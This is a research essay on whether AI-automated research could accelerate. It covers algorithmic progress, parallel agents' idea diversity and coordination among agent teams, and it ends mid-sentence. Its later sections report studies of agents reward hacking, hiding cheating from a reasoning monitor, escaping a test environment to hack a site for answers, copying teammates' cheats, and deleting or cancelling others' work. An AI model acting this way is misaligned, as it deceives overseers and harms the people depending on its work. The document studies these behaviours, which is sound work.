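Large experiments matter most if new algorithms work differently in large models. An earlier study estimated that better algorithms made training language models 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested the main innovations of that period on small models and found a combined gain of less than tenfold. Adding published estimates for innovations they hadn't tested still left the total below a hundredfold.

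Most of the missing gain seems to come from two changes that help large models more than small ones. One was the switch to the Transformer from the LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text one piece at a time. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less computing than the LSTM to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times less to reach a better one. The advantage is about 350 times when extrapolated to the computing that a typical notable model used in 2023, which was far less than the largest training runs used. The other change was a better balance between model size and the amount of training text, which was worth another 3.7 times. Together, the two changes account for 88% of the gain that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale. Their own models had at most 29 million parameters (weights), so the figures for large models depend on extrapolating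 a trend far beyond the sizes they tested.

If this is right, some of the apparent progress in algorithms came from growth in computing power and would stop if the stock of chips stopped growing. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a model's capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of its algorithms and T is the computing power used to train it. With T fixed, better algorithms stop helping once A reaches T.

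A software intelligence explosion, however, would take place on a huge stock of chips. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) explains that when the value of new algorithms depends on scale, the gain on a fixed budget may be much greater if that budget is large. The past may also be a poor guide, because companies were buying ever more chips and so looked for algorithms that suit ever larger training runs. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips could look for algorithms that make better use of small runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. Nobody knows how many such algorithms remain to be found.

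### Can smaller experiments replace large ones?

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) responds to the shortage of chips mainly by arguing that better algorithms reduce the computing each experiment needs. If training a model of a given ability takes half as much computing, a laboratory can run twice as many experiments with models of that ability. But it can't run any more near-frontier experiments, because the frontier model also becomes more capable, and an experiment near that scale still takes the same share of the chips.

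Forethought answers that near-frontier experiments have been getting scarcer for ten years and progress hasn't slowed. Cunningham and colleagues cite growth rates that fit this account. The computing used in training runs has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, while the world's stock of AI chips is now growing about 3.3-fold a year. Continued progress despite this scarcity is good evidence that research doesn't need a fixed number of near-frontier experiments. But total computing power grew enormously over the same decade, so researchers could run far more experiments of every smaller size. In a software intelligence explosion, only better algorithms could allow a similar increase in experiments.

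The results of the small experiments also have to hold for large models. Forethought points out that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. This shows that researchers can predict how a known method will perform at a larger scale, but it is harder to predict whether a new idea will work there.

Better evidence comes from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible on eight chips. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* reports that the competitors' improvements help a model with 1.5 billion parameters almost as much as the original 124-million-parameter model. But some improvements work only at one size, and the competition's founder doesn't expect every improvement to carry over to larger models.

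Small experiments greatly understated the advantage of the Transformer, one of the two big changes that Gundlach and colleagues identified. They did show that it was better, though, so a laboratory that relied on them would still have made the right choice. They were more misleading about the other change, the balance between model size and data. An influential formula from 2020 recommended too little data for large models, partly because the experiments behind it were too small. A laboratory short of chips could therefore follow a wrong result for some time before running a test large enough to expose it.

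### Does training time set a speed limit?

The most capable models can take several months to train. If every new generation needs two months of training, a laboratory can produce at most six generations a year, however many AI researchers it has. This limits the speed of a take-off, but a take-off with six large improvements in a year could still be fast. Progress could keep accelerating only if training runs became shorter or less necessary.

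Forethought expects laboratories to use gains in training efficiency both to build better models and to shorten training. If training becomes 30 times more efficient, for example, a laboratory could use a factor of ten to build a better model and the remaining factor of three to finish sooner. If each run took a third as long as the one before, starting from two months, the whole series would take only three months. But Forethought also estimates that training efficiency doubles about every six months, and at that pace a thirtyfold gain takes nearly two and a half years. Research would already have to be much faster for training times to shrink that quickly.

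The NanoGPT speedrun shows that training time can fall substantially on the same hardware. Gundlach estimates a total gain of roughly thirtyfold, almost all of it from needing fewer calculations. The competitors could use the whole gain for speed because their target never changes, but a company that wants each model to be better than the last has to use some of it to improve capability. Forethought argues that companies would choose shorter training runs during a take-off, since a model that took months to train would be out of date by the time it was finished.

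A laboratory can also improve a model without training a new one from scratch. It can write better instructions, give the model short additional training, or build "scaffolding", software that lets a model use tools or work with other copies of itself. Forethought cites an analysis in which one such change often improved performance more than a fivefold increase in training compute, at least on particular tasks. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that "reasoning" models, which generate long chains of reasoning before answering, gain about as much as they would from a tenfold increase in the computing used in the main stage of training. But those models use much more computing for each answer, so a laboratory could run fewer of them on a fixed stock of chips.

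Forethought concludes that training time would probably delay a software intelligence explosion but not prevent it. It is more cautious about the shortage of experimental compute, estimating a 10 to 40% chance that better software could still match the effect of a 100,000-fold increase in training compute within a year.

### Did past improvements have to come in order?

Many teams could look for improvements at the same time if most improvements work independently, but extra teams would have to wait if each one works only once others are in place. Ho and Whitfill suspect that some innovations do have to come in sequence. Researchers could test this on past improvements by adding them to an older training method, first separately and then in combination. An improvement that helps just as much on its own as in combination doesn't depend on the others. If improvements do depend on one another,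 their combined gain should be larger than the separate gains multiplied together.

Gundlach and colleagues did part of this test and found the opposite. Multiplying the gains from each improvement gives 21.7, but together the improvements made training only 7.9 times more efficient, so they mostly overlapped. Separate teams could have tested them at the same time, but the combined gain would have been smaller than their separate results suggested. However, the test covered only a few well-known innovations, and some of them, such as newer ways of representing word positions in a Transformer, would have had little use before the Transformer existed.

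The NanoGPT speedrun would allow a fuller test, because the competition keeps a detailed record of every winning entry. One result already gives some support to those who expect a fast take-off. According to Gundlach, a parallel contest for a larger model adopted most of the original contest's improvements in essentially one step. Even if people had to discover the improvements one after another, they didn't have to repeat the sequence to use them elsewhere.

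Testing old improvements can't show whether anyone would have thought of them without the earlier ones. Trammell proposes an experiment that could. It would give larger and larger groups of AI agents the NanoGPT problem for a fixed time and measure how much progress each group makes. Varying the time as well would help. A thousand agents working for one day do as much total work as ten agents working for a hundred days, so if the thousand make less progress, the difference measures what is lost by working all at once. Some of that loss would come from waiting for results, and some from agents having the same ideas.

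## Do a thousand copies of one model have a thousand different ideas?

Trammell explains that extra researchers speed up progress only if they do different things, and contrasts research with making cars. If a car company doubles its factories, workers and materials, it can make at least twice as many cars, and the second car is as useful as the first. But a second paper describing the same new algorithm is worth almost nothing, however much work went into it.

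Copies of an AI model start with the same weights, and so with the same habits and blind spots. Human researchers repeat one another's work too, but they differ in training and taste. Making every copy cleverer wouldn't make them less alike. Trammell suggests that quantum mechanics might have developed faster with one Einstein and one Bohr than with a hundred Einsteins. Lambert shares this worry in the Interconnects essay, where he writes that similar models are "sampling from the same distribution of solutions".

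Copies of a language model don't all give the same answer, because the model generates its words partly at random. But they all share the same bias toward some answers over others. How much that bias matters depends on what the laboratory wants from the copies.

### Averaging a thousand opinions

Suppose a laboratory asks a thousand copies of a model how likely a new training method is to work, and takes the average. If the copies make independent errors, the errors mostly cancel out. If they share a bias, the average keeps it. Survey statisticians face this problem when they interview several people from one household, and Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, apply their correction to repeated attempts by AI models:

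effective number of attempts = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of attempts and ρ is the correlation between any two of them, from 0 if they are independent to 1 if they are always right or wrong together. Correlated attempts tend to err in the same direction, which multiplies the variance of their total by 1 + (n − 1)ρ, and the formula divides by that factor. With a correlation of 0.1, ten attempts count as 5.3 independent attempts, a hundred as 9.2 and a thousand as 9.9. The count can never exceed 1/ρ, which is ten in this case.

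Real correlations can be much higher than 0.1. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), models rated each item ten times, and the ten ratings were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. Using different models helps, but only somewhat. Bay and Yearick cite a study of nine different models acting as judges, whose errors had an average correlation of 0.39, making the nine judges worth about two independent ones.

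### Searching for one good idea

A laboratory looking for a better algorithm doesn't want an average. It doesn't matter if 999 agents fail, as long as one succeeds and the laboratory can tell which. If each attempt succeeds with probability s, and the attempts are independent, then:

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − s)^n

Correlation lowers this chance. In Bay and Yearick's model, each problem has its own success rate, which all the copies share. Every copy has a fair chance on a few problems and almost no chance on most. The overall chance is the average of the formula across the problems. The table assumes an average success rate of 1%. Its last column also assumes a correlation of 0.1, with success rates following a beta distribution, a standard choice for quantities between 0 and 1.

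| Attempts | Effective number for averaging (ρ = 0.1) | At least one success, independent | At least one success, correlated (ρ = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.3 | 9.6% | 6.8% |
| 100 | 9.2 | 63% | 21% |
| 1,000 | 9.9 | over 99.99% | 35% |
| 10,000 | just under 10 | practically 100% | 47% |

A thousand correlated attempts have the same chance of success as about 43 independent ones. That is far fewer than a thousand but more than the ten given by the averaging formula, which therefore underestimates how much the copies help with search. The remaining unsolved problems are those all the copies find hard, and halving the chance of failure takes about 2,200 times as many attempts.

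Often there is no sharp line between success and failure, and the laboratory just keeps the best result. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, use an approximation for this case that assumes independent scores on a bell curve:

expected best of N attempts ≈ μ + σ√(2 ln N)

The best of ten attempts scores on average 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of a hundred 2.5, the best of a thousand 3.2 and the best of ten thousand 3.9. A correlation of 0.1 between attempts reduces these gains by only about 5%, so a thousand correlated attempts are as good as roughly 570 independent ones.

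The bigger problem is that the gain grows slowly even without correlation. If a laboratory keeps the best of N attempts and starts the next round from there, its speed grows with the square root of ln N. That is slower than any power law, however small its exponent λ, so each doubling of the workforce increases speed by a smaller percentage than the last. Such increasingly diminishing returns could prevent self-sustaining acceleration. But this result depends on the quality of ideas following a bell curve. If a few ideas are vastly better than the rest, the best of N can grow as a power of N, as most forecasts assume.

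The gains did level off quickly in one set of experiments. Wang and colleagues gave agents running Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small model, twelve hours on each of twelve tasks, such as speeding up code for AI chips and writing a computer-checkable mathematical proof. The best of 20 independent agents achieved 60 to 94% of the gain that about a hundred agents achieved.

On problems with a definite answer, additional attempts can remain useful for longer. Bay and Yearick reanalysed an older Llama model's 10,000 attempts at each of a set of competition mathematics problems. Only 27% of the attempts were right, but the model found at least one right answer to 98% of the problems. When they compared separate sessions of another small model on the same problems, they found almost no correlation beyond what the problems' difficulty explained. So the copies do make fresh attempts, but the same problems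 are hard for all of them.

A right answer also helps only if someone can recognise it. That second model found a right answer to 88% of the problems when given 256 attempts at each, but its most common answer was right for only 45%. A laboratory can check automatically whether a program runs faster, but it needs experimental compute to find out which of a thousand new training methods works best.

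### How similar are the models' ideas?

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected 50 responses from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests. To measure similarity, they converted each response into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings had similar numbers. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among one model's responses to a request was above 0.8, where 1 is the maximum. Responses from different models were nearly as similar, with averages from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote identical mottos when asked for one for a self-help page.

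The models converge less than these numbers suggest. Jiang and colleagues compared them with the similarity of responses to unrelated requests, which is only 0.1 to 0.2. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) found that even when two responses answered the same request with different ideas, 20 to 32% of pairs scored above 0.8. The original study's pairs scored that high two to three times as often, so some of the convergence is real. But nobody has measured how similar people's answers to these requests would be. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the responses compared time to a river, as people have done since Heraclitus.

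The other metaphors included a pickpocket, a glacier and a calligrapher, and many appeared only a few times. If research ideas follow the same pattern, a thousand copies would produce some unusual ideas, but most copies would work on the obvious one.

In *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026) had groups of agents discuss a topic and write research proposals, more than 10,000 in all. As the groups grew from three agents to seven, the effective number of different ideas per agent fell from 1.03 to 0.47, so the total rose only from about 3.1 to 3.3. Chen and colleagues mostly blame the discussion, in which agents drift towards agreement, rather than a lack of ideas in the model. Groups of agents playing junior researchers produced far more varied proposals than groups playing experts from different fields, though the experts' proposals scored slightly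 higher for quality.

### One planner or many

A single agent can plan many experiments at once without accidentally repeating itself. SkyPilot, which makes software for running computing jobs across clouds, gave one Claude Code agent 16 GPUs to work on *autoresearch*. In this project, an agent edits the training code of a small language model, trains the model for five minutes and keeps changes that help. In eight hours, SkyPilot's agent submitted about 910 experiments, around 700 of which gave valid results, and cut the model's prediction error by 2.87%.

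With one GPU, the agent would have had to try one change at a time. With 16, it tested 10 to 13 at once and could see how they interacted. For example, it tried six model widths in a single five-minute wave and found that a wider model helped more than any setting it had tuned before. About three-quarters of the improvement came from the first 200 experiments, and each of the last 200 added almost nothing.

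SkyPilot reports that the agent reached its best result nine times faster than it would have with one GPU. But the one-GPU time is simulated, and nine is also the ratio of experiments per hour between the two setups. A real agent with one GPU would have seen each result before choosing the next experiment, so it might have needed fewer experiments, or it might have got stuck. Only one agent planned the experiments, so the run shows the effect of adding chips rather than researchers.

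Separate agents can repeat one another's work. *Stateless Language Agents* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes two agents that started from the same version of a program, built the same feature and got the same score. They overlapped again on the next feature, even though one had posted a note claiming it.

### Ten thousand agents and the Navier–Stokes problem

The most impressive counterexample to this pessimism is a September 2026 run. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how roughly 10,000 agents, working in parallel, proved that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds in a finite time. Mathematicians had been trying to settle the question for about 90 years. The agents took 88 hours, and converting the proof into a computer-checkable form took another 17.

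OpenAI's researchers split the agents into groups whose members could message one another. They asked some groups to prove that the flow always stays smooth and others to prove that it can break down, and they encouraged the groups to try different approaches. Later, they used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect each group's most useful insights and pass them on to other groups, including the one that found the solution.

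The run started as an attempt on all the open Millennium Prize problems, after the researchers heard a rumour that someone had solved two of them. Nearly a hundred agents then took about 50 hours to solve a problem related to Navier–Stokes, about the Euler equations for fluids without viscosity. OpenAI took this as a sign that Navier–Stokes was the most promising target, so it moved agents to that problem and gave them the Euler solution. It also switched to a better version of the model during the run.

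The central strategy wasn't new. According to Quanta Magazine, OpenAI's agents relied heavily on work by the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, whose approach differed radically from the one most of their colleagues were using. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge also relied heavily on that work when they used AI models to solve several closely related problems. They announced their results twelve hours before OpenAI did. Buckmaster accuses OpenAI of adopting the pair's method after hearing of their progress. OpenAI denies that their work influenced its proofs, though Scientific American reports that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof used a similar method. OpenAI's Euler proof used a quite different one.

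The run shows that thousands of agents can work on one hard problem without coordination problems overwhelming them. It is strong evidence against the idea that copies of a model are useless beyond the first few dozen. But nobody knows how much the last 9,000 agents contributed, because a success after 88 hours is compatible with very different speedups. If 5% of the work was serial, Amdahl's law implies that a single agent would have needed 73 days. Under the power law with a λ of 0.7, it would have needed more than six years.

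To tell them apart, OpenAI would have to give the same problem to teams of 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 agents, several times each, using the same model and starting material. The Euler result can't serve as a second data point, because it was a different problem and the Navier–Stokes agents began with its solution. The experiment would be expensive, since OpenAI put the cost of solving Navier–Stokes in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Mathematics suits large teams unusually well, because a computer can check a finished proof without running any experiments.

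### Engineering different ideas

Trammell thinks the similarity of today's models is a severe but not permanent limitation. Neural networks are far easier to change than brains. Trammell expects teams of AIs to become more diverse than human teams if developers invest enough in fine-tuning (short additional training) and in models that keep learning as they work.

The simplest way to get different ideas from a model is to ask for them. Schaeffer and colleagues tried prompts such as one telling the model that it is a poet known for startling imagery. The responses became much more varied by their numerical measures, and the most common idea's share of the classifiable responses fell from 48% to about 35%. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, an increase that could have been due to chance.

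Another option is to mix models. *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (Yang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tested teams of small models that answered questions by vote. Teams of identical agents stopped improving at about four members. Two agents with different models and personas got 67.7% of the answers right, while sixteen identical agents got 65.3%. The figure for identical agents is an average over three models, though, so some of the mixed pair's advantage may come from including a better model. A laboratory with one model far ahead of the rest would also have to weigh the benefit of variety against the loss from using weaker models.

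Dividing the agents into small teams seems to work better than putting them all in one group. Wang and colleagues compared ten teams of ten, each with its own online forum, with a single team of a hundred. The separate teams did 8 to 30% better on all four tasks used for this comparison. Across all twelve tasks, they also beat a hundred independent agents by 27% on average. Agents in a team copy one another's best solutions, which helps a small team but draws a large one towards a single approach. The single large teams had only one to five runs per size, so the exact margins are uncertain. *AutoScientists* (2026) offers some support, as its largest group of agents was never the best.

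Zhang and colleagues used an "Advisor" agent to avoid duplication. It reads a summary of all the results so far and assigns each worker a different experiment. The Advisor used less than 0.6% of the tokens. When they removed its assignments, the workers went back to building the same feature repeatedly. With the Advisor, going from one worker to fifteen cut the elapsed time by a factor of 6.6 to 7.3, which fits a λ of about 0.7 if the results are equally good. On one task, larger teams got nearly the same results as the smallest on the same token budget, but the best team size varied by task.

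Agents can also get stuck on their own earlier ideas. In *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (Tan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), four agents working in parallel did no better at improving a small language model's training than one agent with the same total budget. On a programming contest problem, agents made smaller and smaller changes as their histories grew. When a team working on that problem stopped making progress, Tan and colleagues deleted everything except its best solution and let it start again. The restarted team improved by 9.2% on average, compared with 1.4% for a team that kept its history.

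All these methods change what the agents see or which existing models they use. None of them does what Trammell suggests, which is to train copies of one model to think differently. Chen and colleagues found that models with stronger alignment training, which teaches a model to behave as its developer wants, produced proposals that were less varied and not much better. If training can narrow a model's ideas, different training might broaden them, but the laboratory would have to avoid making the ideas worse.

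## Would delegated AI agents pursue the same goal?

Training agents to think differently could also leave them with different goals, and a laboratory with thousands of agents can't watch what each one does. Economists call this the *principal–agent problem*. A principal hands a task to an agent, who knows more about the work than the principal and may prefer a different result. For example, a mechanic knows whether a car needs new brakes, but the customer doesn't, and the mechanic earns more by replacing them. Companies deal with such conflicts through bonuses, supervision and the threat of dismissal, all of which cost money.

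In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) applies this theory to AI. Suppose someone tells an AI agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The instruction doesn't settle which methods are acceptable, when the agent should ask for permission, or whether it may pass part of the job to other agents. Kolt doubts that the usual remedies will work well, because AI agents act at unprecedented speed and scale and make decisions that people can't interpret.

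AI agents' goals can diverge even though they don't need a salary. The simplest cause is that they work for different people. If every researcher in a laboratory has an agent, and each agent tries to get its own researcher's experiments run on the shared chips, the agents compete even if they are all copies of one model. Dividing up a project can have a similar effect. If a manager asks an agent to make one module pass its tests, the agent may ignore a fault in how the modules fit together, because nobody gave it that job.

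Training is a harder cause to remove. Developers often reward a model for passing an automatic check, so a model can earn the reward without doing the work, which researchers call *reward hacking*. The UK's AI Security Institute reports in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that it found cheating in all of its tests of what models can do. According to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a group of OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment in July 2026 and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for the answers to a cybersecurity test.

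Punishing cheating can backfire. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) cites an experiment in which developers penalised a model whenever a monitor found signs of cheating in its written reasoning. Under strong training, the model kept cheating but hid its intentions.

### Wei Dai's argument and Hanson's reply

If developers could give every agent the same goal, the gains might be enormous. Wei Dai (2019), in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, argued that this would remove most of what stops organisations from growing. Large companies have many advantages over small ones, but the cost of coordinating people rises faster than their number, and a company stops growing when that cost cancels out the advantages.

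Wei Dai attributes most of this cost to differences in values. Managers have to audit their staff, and people withhold information when sharing it would hurt them. Copies of one AI that all served the same person would have no reason to hide anything, so they could ask one another and trust the answers. Wei Dai concludes that the most efficient economy might be one controlled by a single AI.

In the comments on the post, Wei Dai applied the argument to self-improvement. Eric Drexler, a researcher on future technologies, had proposed that advanced AI would consist of many separate services, each built for a particular task. Wei Dai replied that a single self-modifying AI would improve faster with the same resources, because it would have no principal–agent problems while researching how to improve itself. If so, the friction that Lambert expects would be much weaker among AIs doing research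 than among human researchers.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected that the main difficulty in Shah's own experience of large companies was that the company's plan was too big and complex to understand easily. Shah had wanted the same things as the company. Wei Dai answered that fully aligned workers could use what Robin Hanson calls the "divisions" model, in which each division runs like a separate company and the chief executive only looks for rare chances to gain by coordinating them. Shah came to agree that conflicts of interest were the larger problem. But the divisions model suits a conglomerate better than an AI laboratory, where the teams' improvements eventually have to work together in one system.

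Hanson was less convinced, writing that "even perfect value matching is consistent with quite poor coordination". Wei Dai asked what the other obstacles were but got no answer, and admitted to some remaining uncertainty. *Real-World Coordination Problems are Usually Information Problems* suggests one obstacle. Someone who makes doilies may know that some customers want them but miss a sale because those customers are hard to find, even though nobody's values conflict.

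### Nine copies with one goal

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, came close to testing this disagreement directly. They compared a single Claude agent with a team of nine copies of the same model, one managing the project and eight writing code. The manager split the work into eight modules, and the coders couldn't message one another.

One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases while keeping the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000, so no program could meet both targets, and the agents had to choose between saving lives and saving money.

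The teams chose differently from single agents, and better models don't reliably solve this problem. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model, the teams' programs caught 59 percentage points fewer of the sepsis cases than single agents' programs did, which means missing 16 or 17 more of the 28 patients with sepsis in the test. The gap was about 35 points for the next two models and between 1 and 5 points for the two weakest. On a second task, recommending popular news articles without spreading misinformation, teams did 3 points worse than single agents with Mythos Preview and 12 to 17 points worse with the other models.

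These results support Hanson. The agents shared a model and a goal, yet together they produced programs that one copy working alone would usually have avoided. Srinivasan and colleagues attribute this to *diffusion of responsibility*, the tendency of each member of a group to leave a problem to the others. On the sepsis task, teams were less likely than a single copy to run the finished program on real data, to notice the missed patients, and to try to fix the problem once they had noticed it.

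Across all five models, single agents caught 24 percentage points more cases than teams. When Srinivasan and colleagues adjusted for whether agents had tested the program, noticed the harm and tried to fix it, the difference shrank to 4 points. This fits their explanation but doesn't prove it, because they didn't assign these behaviours at random. On the news task, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

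Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to consider the safety of the whole system. A group chat helped some models on the sepsis task. The best remedy was to have the manager write a document setting out the safety requirements and make one coder responsible for the safety of the finished program, with authority to change any file. On the sepsis task, this brought the teams back to the level of single agents. On the news task, it nearly did so for every model except Opus 4.6, whose teams remained 8 points behind.

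That remedy supports Wei Dai's side of the argument. Agents with the same goal still need someone in charge of the whole, but they may not need the bonuses and audits that human companies use. It is less clear how well the remedy works at scale. One agent can check how eight modules fit together, but it would have far more to read if 10,000 agents worked on the project.

### One agent for each user

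*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied agents that work for different people. In 25 of its 77 scenarios, four to sixteen researchers shared an overnight token budget too small for all their jobs. Either one agent coordinated everyone's requests, or each researcher had their own agent and the agents could message one another. The score was the value of the completed work as a share of the best possible result.

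With Claude Opus 5, the coordinator achieved 64% of the best result and the separate agents achieved 30%. With the weaker Sonnet 5, the coordinator achieved 32% and the separate agents 12%. When the agents couldn't message one another, they achieved only 7% with Opus 5 and 2% with Sonnet 5.

Research teams compete for experimental compute in much the same way, so these losses matter for a take-off. The losses also seem to get worse as teams grow. The share of agents that did anything at all fell from 82% in teams of four to 25% in teams of sixteen for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and from 66% to 10% for Sonnet 5. If this continued in larger teams, the growing friction could prevent self-sustaining acceleration. But the larger teams also faced different scenarios, and a laboratory would run far more than sixteen agents.

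Low scores were associated with agents starting late or never, and especially with agents spending tokens on jobs they didn't finish. Open conflict doesn't seem to explain the losses. GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or cut back other researchers' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, but runs with this interference usually had higher scores.

In another set of scenarios, personal assistants filled a shared food order or booked a trip together. One user had a particular request, such as ordering only a side dish. In at least 94% of completed runs, someone had sent this request to the agent that placed the order, but that agent had the message in its context in time in only 47 to 67%. Many requests failed for lack of information, so Hanson's point applies here even though the agents worked for different people.

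The remedies varied by setting. For the shared token budget, Paliskara and colleagues added a team leader with instructions to rank jobs by value. The teams then did better than the coordinator when there were four or eight users, but not sixteen. In a clinic where patients' agents competed for appointments, stricter instructions about booking urgent patients raised Opus 5's success rate from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the coordinator's 84.3%.

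Putting one agent in charge made almost no difference for the personal assistants. When Paliskara and colleagues reran failed Opus 5 runs with one agent in charge of checkout, 47% succeeded, compared with 46% when they reran them without changes. Software that blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages raised the success rate to 73%. A laboratory might therefore have to find a separate remedy for each kind of shared work, although it could then give that remedy to every copy at once.

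### Cheating that spreads

When agents build on one another's work, they can copy one another's misconduct. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most of which tried to solve programming problems where one test was wrong, so correct code always failed it. Vaid forbade these agents to tailor their code to that test and told them to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task.

When agents using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams whose members could read one another's earlier submissions, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat that had passed the automatic check, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. When Vaid added one sentence telling lone agents that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, 44% cheated.

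Rejecting cheats only partly stopped them from spreading. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw one in the shared record still cheated. Vaid considers two explanations. Agents may treat acceptance as permission, which would explain why they copied accepted cheats more often. Agents can also learn a working method from the record, which would explain why many copied rejected cheats too.

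Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which saw the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When the shared record was empty, only 2 of 159 agents in teams of 256 cheated, so team size alone didn't cause the cheating.

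Warnings from honest agents worked better before the system had judged a cheat than after it had accepted one. After a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents copied an unjudged cheat, while 82% copied an accepted one. In a separate experiment with unjudged work, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. Vaid recommends accepting code only after it passes hidden tests, though the experiments didn't try this.

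Replacing an agent with a new one also reduced cheating. Agents that had seen a cheat accepted cheated on their next problem in the same conversation 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that hadn't. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, it cheated 39% of the time if the first agent had seen a cheat accepted and 32% if it hadn't.

Some models cheat much less than others. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. But good behaviour in one setting doesn't guarantee it elsewhere. The same model cheated in 4.1% of runs in the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a set of safety tests that the security startup Gray Swan launched in December 2026.

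The tracker measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. In one example from Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of files, so it deleted a file that another team was still using. The rates vary enormously:

| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
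| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Even the lowest rate would matter in a large workforce. If each agent independently has a 0.8% chance of cheating on a task, the chance that at least one does so is about 8% among ten agents, 55% among a hundred and almost 100% among a thousand. In a large laboratory where every agent can see every result, agents would therefore probably see some results that others obtained by cheating.

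The harm from cheating depends on how readily other agents copy it. Among agents that behave like GPT-5.6 Luna, cheating would become much more common as the workforce grew, but it would level off once nearly every agent had seen another agent cheat. After that, cheating would waste a roughly constant share of the work, which would slow research but not stop it from accelerating.

### What checking costs

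A laboratory can check its agents' work, but checking takes time and computing power. Suppose that a share p of tasks contains an error, each undetected error costs h, and a check costs c and catches a share d of the errors. Checking is worthwhile when:

p × d × h > c

For example, suppose that 5% of tasks contain an error, each error would waste 50 hours of other agents' work, and a check catches 80% of them. The check saves an average of two hours per task, so it is worth doing if it takes less time than that. If better training reduces the error rate to 0.8%, the check saves only 19 minutes. More reliable agents therefore need less checking, unless their errors also become more harmful. Errors could easily become more harmful in a take-off, because a false result could introduce errors into every later generation of models that builds on it.

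Copying also makes errors more harmful. If one accepted cheat leads three other agents to cheat, the harm is about four times as great. Vaid's results show that a check may prevent less harm than its detection rate suggests. The AI reviewer caught over 99% of the cheats, but the rejected code stayed in the record, where other agents copied it.

How many errors a reviewer catches depends on what it looks for. Vaid's reviewer used the same model as the agents it checked, yet it caught nearly every cheat, because the rule was explicit and the violation was visible in the code. In the experiment by Srinivasan and colleagues, the reviewers were also copies of the model they checked, but they did not reliably close the safety gap. The failure there appeared only when all the modules ran together.

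The laboratory also needs enough checkers. If checking a task takes 5% as long as doing it, one checker can cover at most 20 workers, so 10,000 agents need at least 500 checkers. If the checkers have to be people, the size of the human staff limits how many agents can do useful work, much as it does when agents wait for a supervisor. If AI agents can do the checking, the laboratory may also need one agent for every 400 workers to check the checkers. Even with further layers of checking, this adds less than 5.3% to the workforce, however many workers there are.

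Checking becomes a greater burden if AI speeds it up less than the work being checked. If agents learn to do a task in a tenth of the time but each check takes as long as before, a checker who could keep up with twenty agents can keep up with only two. If a result can be checked convincingly only by running another experiment, the laboratory also needs spare chips.

### When is an imperfect agent good enough?

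A laboratory can delegate to agents that don't perfectly share its goals, just as people hire financial advisers who want to earn fees. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) sets out when it makes sense for a principal to delegate to a more competent agent with different goals. The decision depends on how accurate the agent's beliefs are, how closely its values match the principal's, and its *reach*, meaning the actions available to it.

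The conditions are very strict if the principal wants to delegate every possible decision. Even with identical values, the principal must have *total trust* in the agent's beliefs:

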